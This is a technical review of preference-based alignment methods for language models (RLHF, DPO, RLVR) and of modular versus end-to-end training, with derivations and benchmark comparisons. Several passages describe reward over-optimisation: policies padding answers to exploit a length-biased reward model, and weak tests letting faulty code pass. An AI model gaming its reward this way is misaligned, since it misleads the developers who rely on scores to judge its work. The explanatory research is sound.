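# Modular and end-to-end training in the preference-based alignment of language models

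## What is divided and what is trained together

In preference-based alignment, developers adjust a language model toward the answers that people judge to be better. It is part of post-training, which follows pre-training, the long first phase in which a network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. A pre-trained network continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, and preference-based alignment is one of the main ways to make it do so. In the end-to-end approach, developers train a single network on judgements of its complete answers and put that network in front of users. In the modular approach, they divide the work among parts with separate jobs and train, test and replace each part on its own. Most real systems combine the two approaches, so anyone comparing them has to specify what the developers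 divided.

Suppose a user asks a pharmacy's online assistant, in a request for a two-sentence answer, whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood-pressure drug, lisinopril. A good answer warns that ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril's effect and strain the kidneys, and tells the user to ask a pharmacist.

In a system made of one preference-trained model, a single network takes the request and produces the answer token by token. Its knowledge of drugs, its tone, its caution and its adherence to the two-sentence limit all depend on the same billions of numerical weights. If it wrongly answers "yes, that's fine", the developer can inspect only the request, the answer and the weights. The cause may be a pre-training document, a bad example answer, or labellers who preferred reassuring replies. The developer cannot tell which from the output, and the usual remedy, more training, can change everything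 else the network does.

A chain handles the same request in steps. A search step fetches a page on drug interactions, a writer (a language model) drafts an answer from it, a safety filter scores the draft and blocks or passes it, and a corrector revises what passes. The chain logs each step. For the same wrong answer, the log might show that the search step fetched a page about paracetamol and that the writer summarised it accurately. The developer would then repair the search index and leave the writer unchanged. But a chain can also fail in the handoff between parts, even when each part passes its own test. A corrector that receives the draft without the user's request may add a third sentence of warning, which breaks the limit and contradicts the first sentence.

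### How judgements become training

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the network to imitate good answers to sample requests, written by people or generated by other models. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, explain why developers seldom stop there. Good example answers are expensive, and qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have a single correct example. People also find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

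The next kind of data therefore consists of comparisons, in which a labeller sees two answers to the same request and marks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, a separate network that takes in a request and an answer and returns a single number, or score. They commonly build it from a language model by replacing the final layer, which predicts tokens, with one that has a single output. Training then adjusts the scores until the gap between two answers' scores predicts how often labellers would choose the higher-scoring one. Under the standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, equal scores predict an even split, a gap of 1 predicts that labellers pick the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Because the predictions depend only on the gaps, adding ten points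 to every score would leave them unchanged, so a single score doesn't measure an answer's quality.

The language model is now trained as the policy, a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. It generates answers to a set of requests, and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable, while limiting the size of each update. Each score covers the whole answer, so if the pharmacy reply is accurate, curt and one sentence too long, the policy gets one number for all of that.

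A reward model only approximates what labellers want, and PPO moves the policy toward whatever scores well. If labellers tended to choose longer answers because these were often more thorough, the reward model may reward length itself, and the policy can then raise its score by padding. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation, in which the policy exploits errors in its reward and the score rises while the answers stop improving or get worse. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has released many RLHF-trained models, lists this kind of length bias as a complication in his *RLHF Book* (2026). Developers usually limit over-optimisation with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The penalty is subtracted from the reward, and it grows as the policy's probabilities drift further from those of the copy. Developers choose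 how strong to make it. A stronger penalty keeps the policy closer to its starting point, which leaves less room both for improvement and for exploiting the reward model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not use a separate reward model. Developers train the policy directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the reference policy again as the anchor. The ratio between the policy's probability for an answer and the reference policy's serves as a score, called the implicit reward. According to the overview *Large Language Models* (2026), DPO also needs less computation than PPO because the policy does not have to generate new answers during training.

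Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the reinforcement learning but replaces the learned score with a check that a program can run, such as whether the final number is right or whether the code passes its tests. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the developers of Mellum 2 chose RLVR because every request in their training data allowed an unambiguous check, so they never had to train a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal". The method works only for qualities that a program can check. A program can count the sentences in the pharmacy reply, but it cannot determine whether the warning is clear enough for a worried patient. These checks can also be exploited, since a thin set of tests will pass faulty code.

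### From dialogue modules to InstructGPT and after

Dividing the work among modules is the older approach. Dialogue systems of the 1990s and 2000s commonly passed a request through separate modules for parsing it, tracking the state of the conversation, choosing the next move and putting that move into words. Large neural networks took over most of these steps, but some safety measures stayed outside them, such as lists of words to block during generation or a second, usually smaller language model that steered the first.

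RLHF came from a different line of work. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games from human choices between clips of play. From 2019 researchers applied the method to language models, first to continue text in a given style and to summarise. InstructGPT extended it to a broad range of instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps that became the standard recipe. The OpenAI team first fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts, using example answers from about 40 contractors. Contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model of 6 billion parameters on the rankings. Finally, the team used PPO to train the policy against that reward model on 31,000 prompts without human labels.

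The steps were not fully independent. The reward model began as an SFT model with its last layer removed, and the team used reward-model scores to choose which SFT checkpoint (saved version) to keep. An error in the reward model could therefore affect the final policy both through the choice of starting checkpoint and through PPO.

Labellers preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the equally large GPT-3 85% of the time (±3 points), or 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full-sized GPT-3, and contractors who had supplied no training data had much the same preferences. These results are strong evidence that the procedure as a whole worked, but weaker evidence about the reward model, because GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions and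 SFT alone had already produced part of the improvement. The reinforcement learning step also took more computation than SFT. For the largest model, *Large Language Models* cites 60 petaflop/s-days for PPO and 4.9 for SFT, both small compared with pre-training.

DPO took some months to catch on. Lambert recalls that no clearly influential model used it until late 2023, when several teams found that it needed a lower learning rate (the size of each training step). The recipe has since grown. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024 that Lambert helped to build, was trained on about a million SFT examples, then about a million preference pairs, and finally about 10,000 prompts in a short run of RLVR.

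Preference learning has become less central to training. In *Rufus-Air*, a recent recipe from Amazon (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), human comparisons, or a model's imitation of them, supply only part of the scoring. The recipe takes an open pre-trained model through eight stages in series: SFT on 9 million examples, then reinforcement learning for reasoning, coding, instruction-following, general tool use, software work and web search, and finally RLHF. It orders the stages mainly by how easily a policy could game the reward. Maths and code checks come early, and the preference reward comes last so that the policy spends less time training on it. Reinforcement learning still scores whole answers or whole runs of actions and adjusts one network.

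### What "end-to-end" leaves open

Classic RLHF is modular in its training signal but end-to-end in how it trains the policy. The signal comes from a separate reward model, which developers can test and retrain by itself. The policy has no such separate part. PPO updates the whole network using the reward model's scores on whole answers, and developers deploy the policy without the reward model. DPO removes the separate reward model from training as well. If end-to-end preference training means adjusting all of one network at once using judgements of its final answers, then RLHF and DPO both qualify, and they differ only in whether those judgements train the network through a reward model or directly.

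DeepSeek-V4, a model family from 2026, is harder to classify as modular or end-to-end. For tasks that no program can check, its developers dropped the separate reward network and had the policy grade answers against written rubrics, using reinforcement learning to improve its grading and answering together. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that this gives robust scoring with few human annotations. It also seems to make errors harder to diagnose, because a blind spot in the network may affect both the answer and the grade, and there is no separately trained scorer to expose it.

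| Arrangement | What supplies the score | Separate from the policy in training? | What answers the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with PPO | A reward model trained on comparisons | Yes | One network |
| DPO | The comparisons, through the policy's own probabilities | No | One network |
| RLVR | A program that checks the answer | Yes, though nobody trains it | One network |
| *DeepSeek-V4*, hard-to-check tasks | The policy, grading by rubric | No | One network |
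| Search, writer, filter and corrector | Any of these, for any trainable part | Depends on the part | Several parts |

Engineers who build chains use the same phrase for nearly the reverse of RLHF. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025) surveys 26 methods for improving systems made of several interacting components. In these methods the deployed system stays modular, but a measure of the final answer drives changes to any or all of its components. The usual mathematics of neural-network training doesn't work through a search engine or a code interpreter, so the methods need substitutes. TextGrad, one of the earliest, uses a language model to criticise the final answer and then turn the criticism into suggestions for each component's prompt. In the pharmacy chain, it would turn a complaint about the missing kidney warning into one suggestion for the search query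 and another for the writer's instructions.

### Four places to divide

Developers can divide the training signal, the deployed system, the task or the weights. Dividing one does not determine whether the others are divided.

InstructGPT's reward model is a separate component that supplies the training signal for the policy. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) concludes that a reward model needs its own validation, and that an update to it counts as a separate change from an update to the policy. This gives an auditor something definite to examine, but it gives less control than it may appear to, because a better reward model changes nothing for users until the developers train the policy again, and that training can change the whole policy.

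The pharmacy chain divides the deployed system. Lee and colleagues describe such a system as a graph where each node has numerical parameters, such as a model's weights, and textual ones, such as its prompt, and the route through the nodes can vary with the request. A developer can tighten the filter's threshold without changing the writer's weights and see the effect on the next request.

One way to divide the work is to split the problem itself among several models. SiriuS, a method in the same survey, gives language models roles such as physicist and mathematician, collects the exchanges that led to good final answers, and fine-tunes each model on its own part of them. The physicist's contribution can be correct but useless, or rough but sufficient, depending on what the mathematician does with it, so a single role is harder to test alone than a filter that checks a writer's complete draft.

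DeepSeek-V4 is also an example of dividing the weights. Its developers trained specialist copies of the model for separate domains, then combined them by on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from its teachers' token probabilities on text the student generated. *Motif 3* (2026) reports a similar design with seven teachers trained from one SFT checkpoint. In this design, the weights are divided only during training, and users interact with a single network.

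### Coherence, diagnosability and component-level control

Coherence means that answers are consistent within one reply, across the turns of a conversation, and across similar requests. Tests of long conversations measure consistency across turns. On one such benchmark, Multi-challenge, Chang and colleagues report a score of 31.1 before their instruction-following stage, 55.8 after it and 65.8 for the finished model. The last ten points came during four stages aimed mainly at other things, which suggests that training one shared network can spread benefits as well as damage. A multi-turn score does not measure whether two patients who word the ibuprofen question differently get compatible advice. The natural measure for that is how often answers to paraphrases of one request contradict each other.

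Diagnosability is the ease with which an investigator can trace a bad output to the part, the data or the reward that caused it. The most direct proxy is how often an investigator correctly identifies the source of a fault planted on purpose, but few training teams publish such results. A weaker proxy is the accuracy of a part tested alone, which has been measured for reward models in RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of labellers in their training groups 72.4% of the time, and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time. Two labellers agreed only 72.6% of the time, so the reward models did about as well as a second labeller would. A team with a misbehaving policy can use such a test to find out whether the reward model still matches its labellers, but the test cannot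 establish that the reward model caused any particular bad answer.

Component-level control is the ability to change one behaviour by changing one part, without affecting other behaviours. Its proxy is the side effect, meaning the change in scores on every test other than the one the developers were targeting. In InstructGPT, RLHF had the side effect of lowering scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues call an alignment tax. They removed most of it by mixing ordinary pre-training text into the PPO updates, a remedy applied to the entire network.

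Lambert is optimistic about side effects. He writes that reinforcement learning can be done surgically and cites Tülu 3, which used only maths prompts in its reinforcement learning and kept its abilities across a broad set of tasks. Chang and colleagues are more cautious, because every later stage updates the same parameters and the order of stages therefore does not protect earlier gains. In their results, the score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real code, rose from 65.6 to 67.8 in the software stage and was back at 65.6 by the end of the two remaining stages. The difference is eleven of the benchmark's 500 problems, and a second evaluation might not reproduce it. Other scores rose over the same two stages. The two accounts are compatible if broad ability survives while individual skills decline. An average over many tests would hide such declines, so a usable measure of control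 has to report each skill separately.

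## What the mathematics says about a separate reward model

RLHF uses a separate reward model to train the policy, and DPO does not. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the RLHF objective and showed that the two methods have the same solution in an idealised setting. Later theorists have asked whether the separate reward model helps or hurts when the ideal conditions fail.

### From comparisons to the DPO loss

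Write x for a request, y for an answer and r(x, y) for the answer's reward. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the probability that labellers prefer one answer to another:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Developers fit the reward model so that the labellers' choices are as probable as possible under this formula.

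Reinforcement learning then searches for the policy π that maximises the penalised reward:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

E[r(x, y)] is the average reward over requests and the policy's answers to them. The reference policy is π₀, and β is the penalty weight. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. It is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the policy's own answers, and it equals zero when the two policies match.

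If the policy is free to take any probabilities at all, this problem has an exact solution:

π⋆(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy π⋆ multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Z(x) is the sum of those products over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. A larger β brings the factors for different answers closer together. Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because there are too many possible answers to sum over. RLHF therefore approaches the optimum by trial and error.

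DPO avoids Z(x) by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the optimal policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π⋆(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a given request. Since the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same request, that term cancels, and what remains predicts labellers' choices from the policy's probabilities alone. For one comparison, with y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one, the DPO loss is:

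−log σ(β log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)))

Each of the two terms inside σ is an implicit reward. The expression is the ordinary reward-model loss with these rewards in place of a separate network's scores, so minimising it fits a reward function and a policy at the same time.

### An example with three answers

Suppose the pharmacy assistant has only three answers to the ibuprofen question. It can say "yes, that's fine", vaguely tell the user to be careful, or give the full warning and refer the user to a pharmacist. The reference policy gives these answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and the penalty weight is 1.

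| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × e^reward | Optimal probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, that's fine" | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | −1.027 |
| Vague caution | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 | −0.027 |
| Full warning | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 0.973 |

The products add up to Z = 2.793, and dividing each by Z gives the optimal probabilities. The full warning becomes the most likely answer, but the penalty keeps its probability below 1. A policy that always gave the full warning would have a reward of 2 and a penalty of log(1/0.2) = 1.61, for a net score of 0.39. The unchanged reference policy scores 0.70. The optimal policy has an average reward of 1.35 and a penalty of 0.32, for a net score of 1.03.

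Every implicit reward in the last column is lower than the true reward by 1.027, which is log Z, so each answer still differs from the next by exactly one point. A reward model trained on enough comparisons would recover the same differences.

DPO reaches the same policy by training directly on the preference data. At the start the policy equals the reference, so all implicit rewards are zero and the formula predicts an even split for every pair. Labellers prefer the full warning to the vague caution 73% of the time, the vague caution to the false reassurance 73% of the time, and the full warning to the false reassurance 88% of the time. Only the probabilities in the table reproduce all three figures.

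### When the two methods agree

The example works because labellers follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the policy can assign any probabilities to answers, comparisons are unlimited and training finds the exact optimum. The reward model must also be able to represent the true reward. Real preference data do not meet the first condition. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that assuming the formula holds is unreasonable when developers pool the choices of many labellers. A majority may prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce such a cycle.

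RLHF and DPO can also produce the same policy when neither model can represent the true reward function, provided that the reward model and the policy's implicit reward cover exactly the same set of reward functions. Both methods then fit the same data with the same candidates and make the same errors. Swamy and colleagues prove a version of this for any number of comparisons, but if the objective includes a reference policy, they must also assume that the policy can represent the unrestricted optimum.

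Developers have no particular reason to expect matching sets. InstructGPT's reward model, for example, was far smaller than its largest policy.

### When a model cannot represent its target

With unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, any difference between the methods must come from what the two models can represent. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work through the possible cases under these assumptions and rank the resulting policies by penalised reward, calculated with the true reward function. They include online DPO, in which the policy generates new pairs of answers during training and receives judgements on them.

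| What the models can represent | Result with unlimited comparisons |
|---|---|
| Both the true reward and the best policy | RLHF and DPO reach the same optimum |
| The true reward, but not the best policy | RLHF does at least as well as DPO or online DPO, and sometimes better |
| The best policy, but not the true reward | DPO does at least as well as RLHF, and sometimes better |
| Neither, with matching sets of reward functions | RLHF and DPO tie, and online DPO can beat both |
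| Neither, with one set larger than the other | Either RLHF or DPO can win |

Most of these results come from one toy problem with small changes. It has three answers, two good ones with equal rewards and a bad one with reward 0, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. The policy is constrained so that any change to the bad answer's score is the average of the changes to the two good answers' scores. This constraint is artificial, but the scores of different answers are also linked in real networks, because the same weights produce all of them.

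In one version, the good answers each have a reward of 12, the penalty weight is 1, and the policy can favor either good answer only up to a limit. RLHF's reward model learns the true rewards. The policy then does best by favoring one good answer as much as it can, which cuts the bad answer's probability from 33% to about 12%, although the other good answer's probability falls to nearly zero. DPO leaves all three answers at one third. The comparisons show the two good answers as tied, so DPO gives them equal implicit rewards. The bad answer gets the same implicit reward because its reward must equal their average. Favoring one good answer would improve DPO's prediction for one pair and worsen it for the other two. Online DPO stays at the same point, even with a sampling method that other researchers designed to bring it closer to the RLHF objective.

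If the restriction applies to the reward model instead of the policy, the result reverses. The best-fitting reward model gives all three answers the same score, so reinforcement learning leaves the policy at the reference. DPO does not use the restricted reward model and finds the optimum.

Online DPO beats RLHF and ordinary DPO when the handicap applies to both models and the true rewards are 24, 12 and 0. The policy cannot rank the answers correctly, because it must place the worst answer between the other two. RLHF and ordinary DPO reach a compromise that gives the best answer a probability of about 59%, while online DPO raises it to 87%. Online DPO draws its pairs from the current policy, so as the best answer becomes more common, fewer pairs compare the middle answer with the worst, which is the one comparison the policy cannot fit. Part of the advantage comes from the data, because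 online DPO in this analysis receives fresh judgements that follow the true reward, while the RLHF reward model receives none.

"Sometimes better" in the table means that Shi and colleagues found at least one example, and the difference may be slight. In one example, a richer set of reward functions leads RLHF to a worse policy than DPO's, because the reward model overestimates the value of the good answers and the policy moves too far. RLHF's policy scores less than 0.00001 lower, on a score of about 0.9. To test whether the main cases carry over to language models, they ran small experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2, using an existing reward model as the ground truth. RLHF did better than online DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers, but worse when they froze most of the reward model's layers and trained the whole policy.

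Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that when the reward is exact but the policy is restricted, DPO can make the policy worse than it was before training. They describe DPO as a projection that finds the closest reward function to the true one that the policy can express, weighting each pair of answers by the number of times it appears in the data. If the policy can express the true reward, the weights don't matter. Otherwise, the result depends on which pairs the labellers happened to see.

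Their example again has three answers, with rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and a reference policy that gives them equal probability. The policy has a single adjustable number, and changing it raises the probability of either the best or the middle answer while lowering the other's. Suppose that nearly all comparisons are between the middle answer and the worst. DPO raises the middle answer's probability because that answer wins these comparisons, and this lowers the best answer's probability. With a penalty weight of 10, the middle answer's probability rises from 33% to about 37%, the best answer's falls to about 30%, and the average reward drops from 2.00 to 1.97. No labeller has made a mistake, and more data of the same kind would not help. If most comparisons had been between the best answer and the middle one, DPO would have raised the best answer's probability instead. RLHF with an accurate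 reward model never lowers the average reward, whatever the mix of pairs.

Gopalan and colleagues propose a repair, AuxDPO, which gives each answer in the training data an extra adjustable number. A constraint ensures that these numbers absorb only the part of the reward that the policy cannot express. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on a general preference dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. These results support the repair, but the main comparison included two other variants of DPO and no RLHF run, so it does not show that AuxDPO matches RLHF. The theory also assumes a large penalty weight, which keeps the policy near the reference.

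It is hard to tell how much of this applies to a network with billions of parameters. Gopalan and colleagues argue that even such a network cannot express every possible reward function, because it has far fewer parameters than there are pairs of requests and answers. That is true, but developers only need the function behind their labellers' choices, and we can't tell from the number of parameters how closely a given network can approximate it.

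### When comparisons are scarce

Developers always have limited comparison data, so RLHF and DPO can differ even if both models can represent their targets. This is because a reward model scores a finished answer, while a policy chooses one token at a time, so its next-token probabilities must reflect how good the rest of the answer is likely to be. The right probability of opening a reply with "Yes", for example, depends on everything that could follow, including "Yes, but ask your pharmacist first". The policy's target therefore combines the reward with a forecast of the continuation, which depends on both the reward and the reference policy, so a simple reward can require a complicated policy.

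Shi and colleagues prove that training a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, can require more comparisons. In their example task, an answer has only two tokens. The first token has d features, and the reward depends on only k of them, where k is much smaller than d. They design the second token so that its expected value depends on many features of the first. A reward model, which scores complete answers, has to identify only the k relevant features, while the policy has to learn a weight for nearly all d features.

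The error is the squared gap between true and estimated reward differences, averaged over the n comparisons in the data. For a reward model that may use at most k of the d features, the error shrinks in proportion to k log d / n. For DPO, no estimation method can achieve an error below d / n, up to a constant factor. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, k log d is about 69 and d is 1,000, so DPO would need roughly 14 times as many comparisons for the same accuracy if the constants were equal.

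The construction favours the reward model. Shi and colleagues fix the second token's weights in advance, use data in which the second token always repeats the first, and give the reward model an estimator built to exploit the small number of relevant features. This estimator generally has to search through combinations of features to find the best k, which soon becomes impractical. They also analyse a faster estimator, but its guaranteed error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. The lower limit for DPO holds only when n is larger than about d², where the faster estimator's guaranteed error is larger than d / n, so the proven advantage depends on the impractical estimator. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems do not directly extend to answers of three or more tokens, although they expect the same intuition to hold.

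Two findings suggest that something similar happens outside the construction. Shi and colleagues cite Yao and colleagues' finding that a reward model fine-tuned on frozen features can work well using 4.2% to 7.5% of those features. In Shi and colleagues' own GPT-2 runs, a separate reward model learned the preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did as the data shrank, over a range of 9,000 to 1,000 comparisons.

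### Why a reward model helps if it adds no information

A reward model contains no information about human preferences beyond what was already in the comparisons used to train it. By the data-processing inequality, processing a dataset can lose information about its source but cannot add any. Answers that the policy generates during reinforcement learning add none either, because the reward model scores them and no person does. Swamy and colleagues set out to explain why two-stage training has usually done better than end-to-end training, even though this reasoning implies that a separate reward model can only hurt.

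Swamy and colleagues first reproduced the gap under tight controls. They trained Pythia models to summarise posts and used GPT-4o to judge the results. Policies and reward models started from the same SFT checkpoint and learned from the same comparisons, and both RLHF and DPO used the DPO loss. For RLHF, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the reward model picked the best and the worst to form a new training pair. Swamy and colleagues call this online DPO, but unlike the method of that name in Shi and colleagues' analysis, it uses no new human judgements. It outperformed ordinary DPO in the same number of training steps, and it also improved a policy that had already been through DPO on the same comparisons.

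Several familiar explanations fitted the results poorly. Two-stage training might keep the policy closer to the reference, but both methods used the same form of penalty. The policy's own samples might make optimisation easier, even if redundant, but then more samples should help further, and nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate. Reward models might be able to use more varied data, but one trained only on comparisons between the SFT model's own summaries could still improve the DPO policy. Swamy and colleagues claim only that none of these factors accounts for the whole gap, not that they have ruled them out.

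They did find that separate reward models predicted held-out preferences better than implicit rewards and were better at picking good summaries from new samples. But both kinds of model started from the same point and used the same data, so this advantage needed explaining.

They favour the explanation that checking an answer is often easier to learn than producing one. Large networks tend to find simple rules first when such rules fit the data, so if the rule behind labellers' choices is simple, a reward model can learn it from relatively few comparisons. Reinforcement learning then considers only policies that are optimal for some simple reward, a much smaller set than all the policies the network could represent. DPO has to search the larger set because its implicit reward is made of token probabilities, which already contain the forecast that makes policies complicated. A policy's implicit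 reward can be computed with just a logarithm, but finding the best policy for a reward requires solving the reinforcement learning problem. Shi and colleagues present their two-token task as a concrete example of this explanation.

Swamy and colleagues reported that a reward model much smaller than the policy chose among sampled summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, and that a larger one did no better. They also derived conditions under which the advantage of a separate reward model should disappear, and tested two of them.

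The advantage should disappear when answers are very short, because there is little continuation to predict. With two-word summaries, online DPO improved the win rate by about one point at most. The advantage should also disappear when judging an answer is as hard as writing it. To test this, the team scored summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary. A perfect judge would have to encode all the human summaries, and a model that encoded them could reproduce them. Online DPO did not improve the score on this task, although another pass of ordinary DPO raised it slightly, which shows that improvement was still possible.

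Both results fit the explanation, but neither excludes the alternatives. Two-word answers also give a policy less room to drift from its training data, so the gap should also shrink if the real cause were better control of drift. In the ROUGE-L test, a reward model that fails to learn the metric supplies poor labels, which would spoil online training under any theory. If the explanation is right, the gap should also vanish with unlimited comparisons, because the data would then completely determine the right policy. Swamy and colleagues varied the dataset's size and found a steady gap of 10 to 12 points. They infer that summarisation would need far more data than they had, which leaves this prediction untested.

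If the explanation is right, a separate reward model would help the pharmacy assistant more with some qualities of its replies than with others. A reward model can learn fairly easily to recognise a reply that is clear and sends the user to a pharmacist. But it needs much of the knowledge that the policy needs to write the answer if it is to recognise that ibuprofen weakens lisinopril, and that a warning about some other pair of drugs is false. Checking a factual answer may therefore be little easier than writing one, unless the reward model has a reference to consult.

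### What expected reward leaves out

The theorems rank policies by expected reward, with or without the penalty, and the experiments use win rates, accuracy and similar averages. None of these measures coherence. Suppose users ask the ibuprofen question in ten equally common wordings. One policy gives a wrong answer 10% of the time on every wording. Another is always right on nine wordings and always wrong on the tenth. They have the same expected reward, but the second policy contradicts itself every time a user switches between the tenth wording and any other. The Bradley-Terry reward r(x, y) scores one answer to one request, so it has no term for agreement between answers to different requests.

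These analyses also do not measure how easily investigators can diagnose failures. In the three-answer example, RLHF and DPO produce identical probabilities and therefore identical mistakes, but RLHF also produces a reward model that investigators can test separately. With DPO they can calculate the implicit reward of any answer, but that score comes from the same weights as the answer and changes whenever the policy does. Shi and colleagues' examples trace failures to a reward model that cannot represent the true reward or to a policy that cannot follow a good reward model, which is possible because the problem specifies the true reward. Investigators of a real system have only labellers' choices, and none of these theorems shows how often the reward model would lead them to the cause of a bad answer.

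## Controlled training runs with and without a separate reward model

Developers cannot decide from theory alone whether to train a separate reward model, because the answer depends on what the networks can represent and how many comparisons there are. Researchers have therefore trained policies both ways from the same starting model, on the same comparisons, and given them the same tests. But RLHF also trains the policy on answers it has just written, while ordinary DPO uses a fixed set of answers collected beforehand. A difference in test results could therefore come from the reward model, the fresh answers or the training algorithm.

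### PPO and DPO on the same comparisons

In the main comparison of *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) started both methods from Tülu 2 13B, an SFT version of Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. They cut each of five preference datasets to at most 60,908 comparisons. For each dataset, both methods used the same comparisons, and the prompts for PPO came from that dataset. They tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks and averaged the scores by category.

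PPO had the higher overall average on all five datasets, by between 0.1 and 1.2 points. The mean lead of 0.7 points was statistically significant. PPO scored 1.3 points higher in reasoning, 2.9 higher in coding and 2.3 higher in safety, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness.

Only the coding gain appeared on every dataset. Almost all of the safety gain came from comparisons made by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote between two models' answers. On that dataset, the PPO policy scored 79.4 for safety and the DPO policy 67.3. On the other four, PPO averaged 0.2 points lower than DPO. Another dataset, Nectar, accounted for most of the reasoning gain (5.4 points) and most of the truthfulness loss (8 points). A developer with different data could therefore see very different effects from switching from DPO to PPO. Ivison and colleagues also noticed that PPO policies were much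 more likely to work through maths problems step by step, which may explain part of the reasoning gain.

The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. The SFT model averaged 56.8 before preference training. DPO on 14 different sets of preference data produced averages from 51.5 to 61.0, so some of the data made the model worse. Dataset size was a poor guide to quality. Training on 9,270 comparisons from HelpSteer gave 58.0, while 158,530 from HH-RLHF, a collection of human judgements on helpfulness and harmlessness, gave 58.1. On the best dataset, UltraFeedback, switching from DPO to PPO raised the average from 61.0 to 62.2. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised it to 62.8, mainly through a five-point gain on a test of school maths.

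Later work also supports the importance of data. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) kept the DPO procedure fixed, compared public preference datasets, and assembled a mixture that outperformed larger individual datasets. Lambert, who co-authored the study by Ivison and colleagues, writes that DPO is "a hair behind" reinforcement learning in controlled comparisons but can still be a reasonable choice because data often matters much more.

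### Fresh answers, a learned judge and the update rule

Fresh answers from the policy being trained can help even without PPO. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) cites several studies in which developers repeated DPO in rounds, collecting new pairs from the updated policy each time, and got much stronger results than from ordinary DPO. Swamy and colleagues also got better results with fresh answers in summarisation runs that all used the DPO loss, with a learned reward model as the judge.

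Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, varied the source of the answers and the quality of the reward model separately. They replaced human labellers with Nemotron-4-340B-RM, a reward model from Nvidia, and treated its scores as the truth. They could then evaluate each method with the same model that had labelled its training data. They started from SFT versions of Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, sampled answers to 120,000 prompts, and scored them with Nemotron-4-340B-RM. For each prompt, they used the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the rest.

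Sun and colleagues' method, reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO), is related to DPO but uses the size of a preference as well as its direction. If the judge scores two answers three points apart, RPO pushes the gap between the policy's implicit rewards for them toward a matching size. The loss works on both stored and new answers, so they could change the source of the answers without changing the loss. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the judge preferred the trained policy's answer to the SFT model's.

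| Method | Answers used in training | Source of the judgements | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Stored | True judge | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| RPO | Stored | True judge | 70.2% | 77.1% |
| RPO | New | True judge | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| RPO | New | Reward model trained on the stored pairs | 57.3% | 52.9% |

RPO had an advantage of about eight points when it trained on new answers scored by the true judge. But this required fresh judgements throughout training, which a developer with a fixed set of human comparisons does not have. That developer must choose between DPO on the stored pairs and reinforcement learning against a reward model trained on them. In these runs, DPO beat reinforcement learning by 13 points on the smaller model and 29 on the larger.

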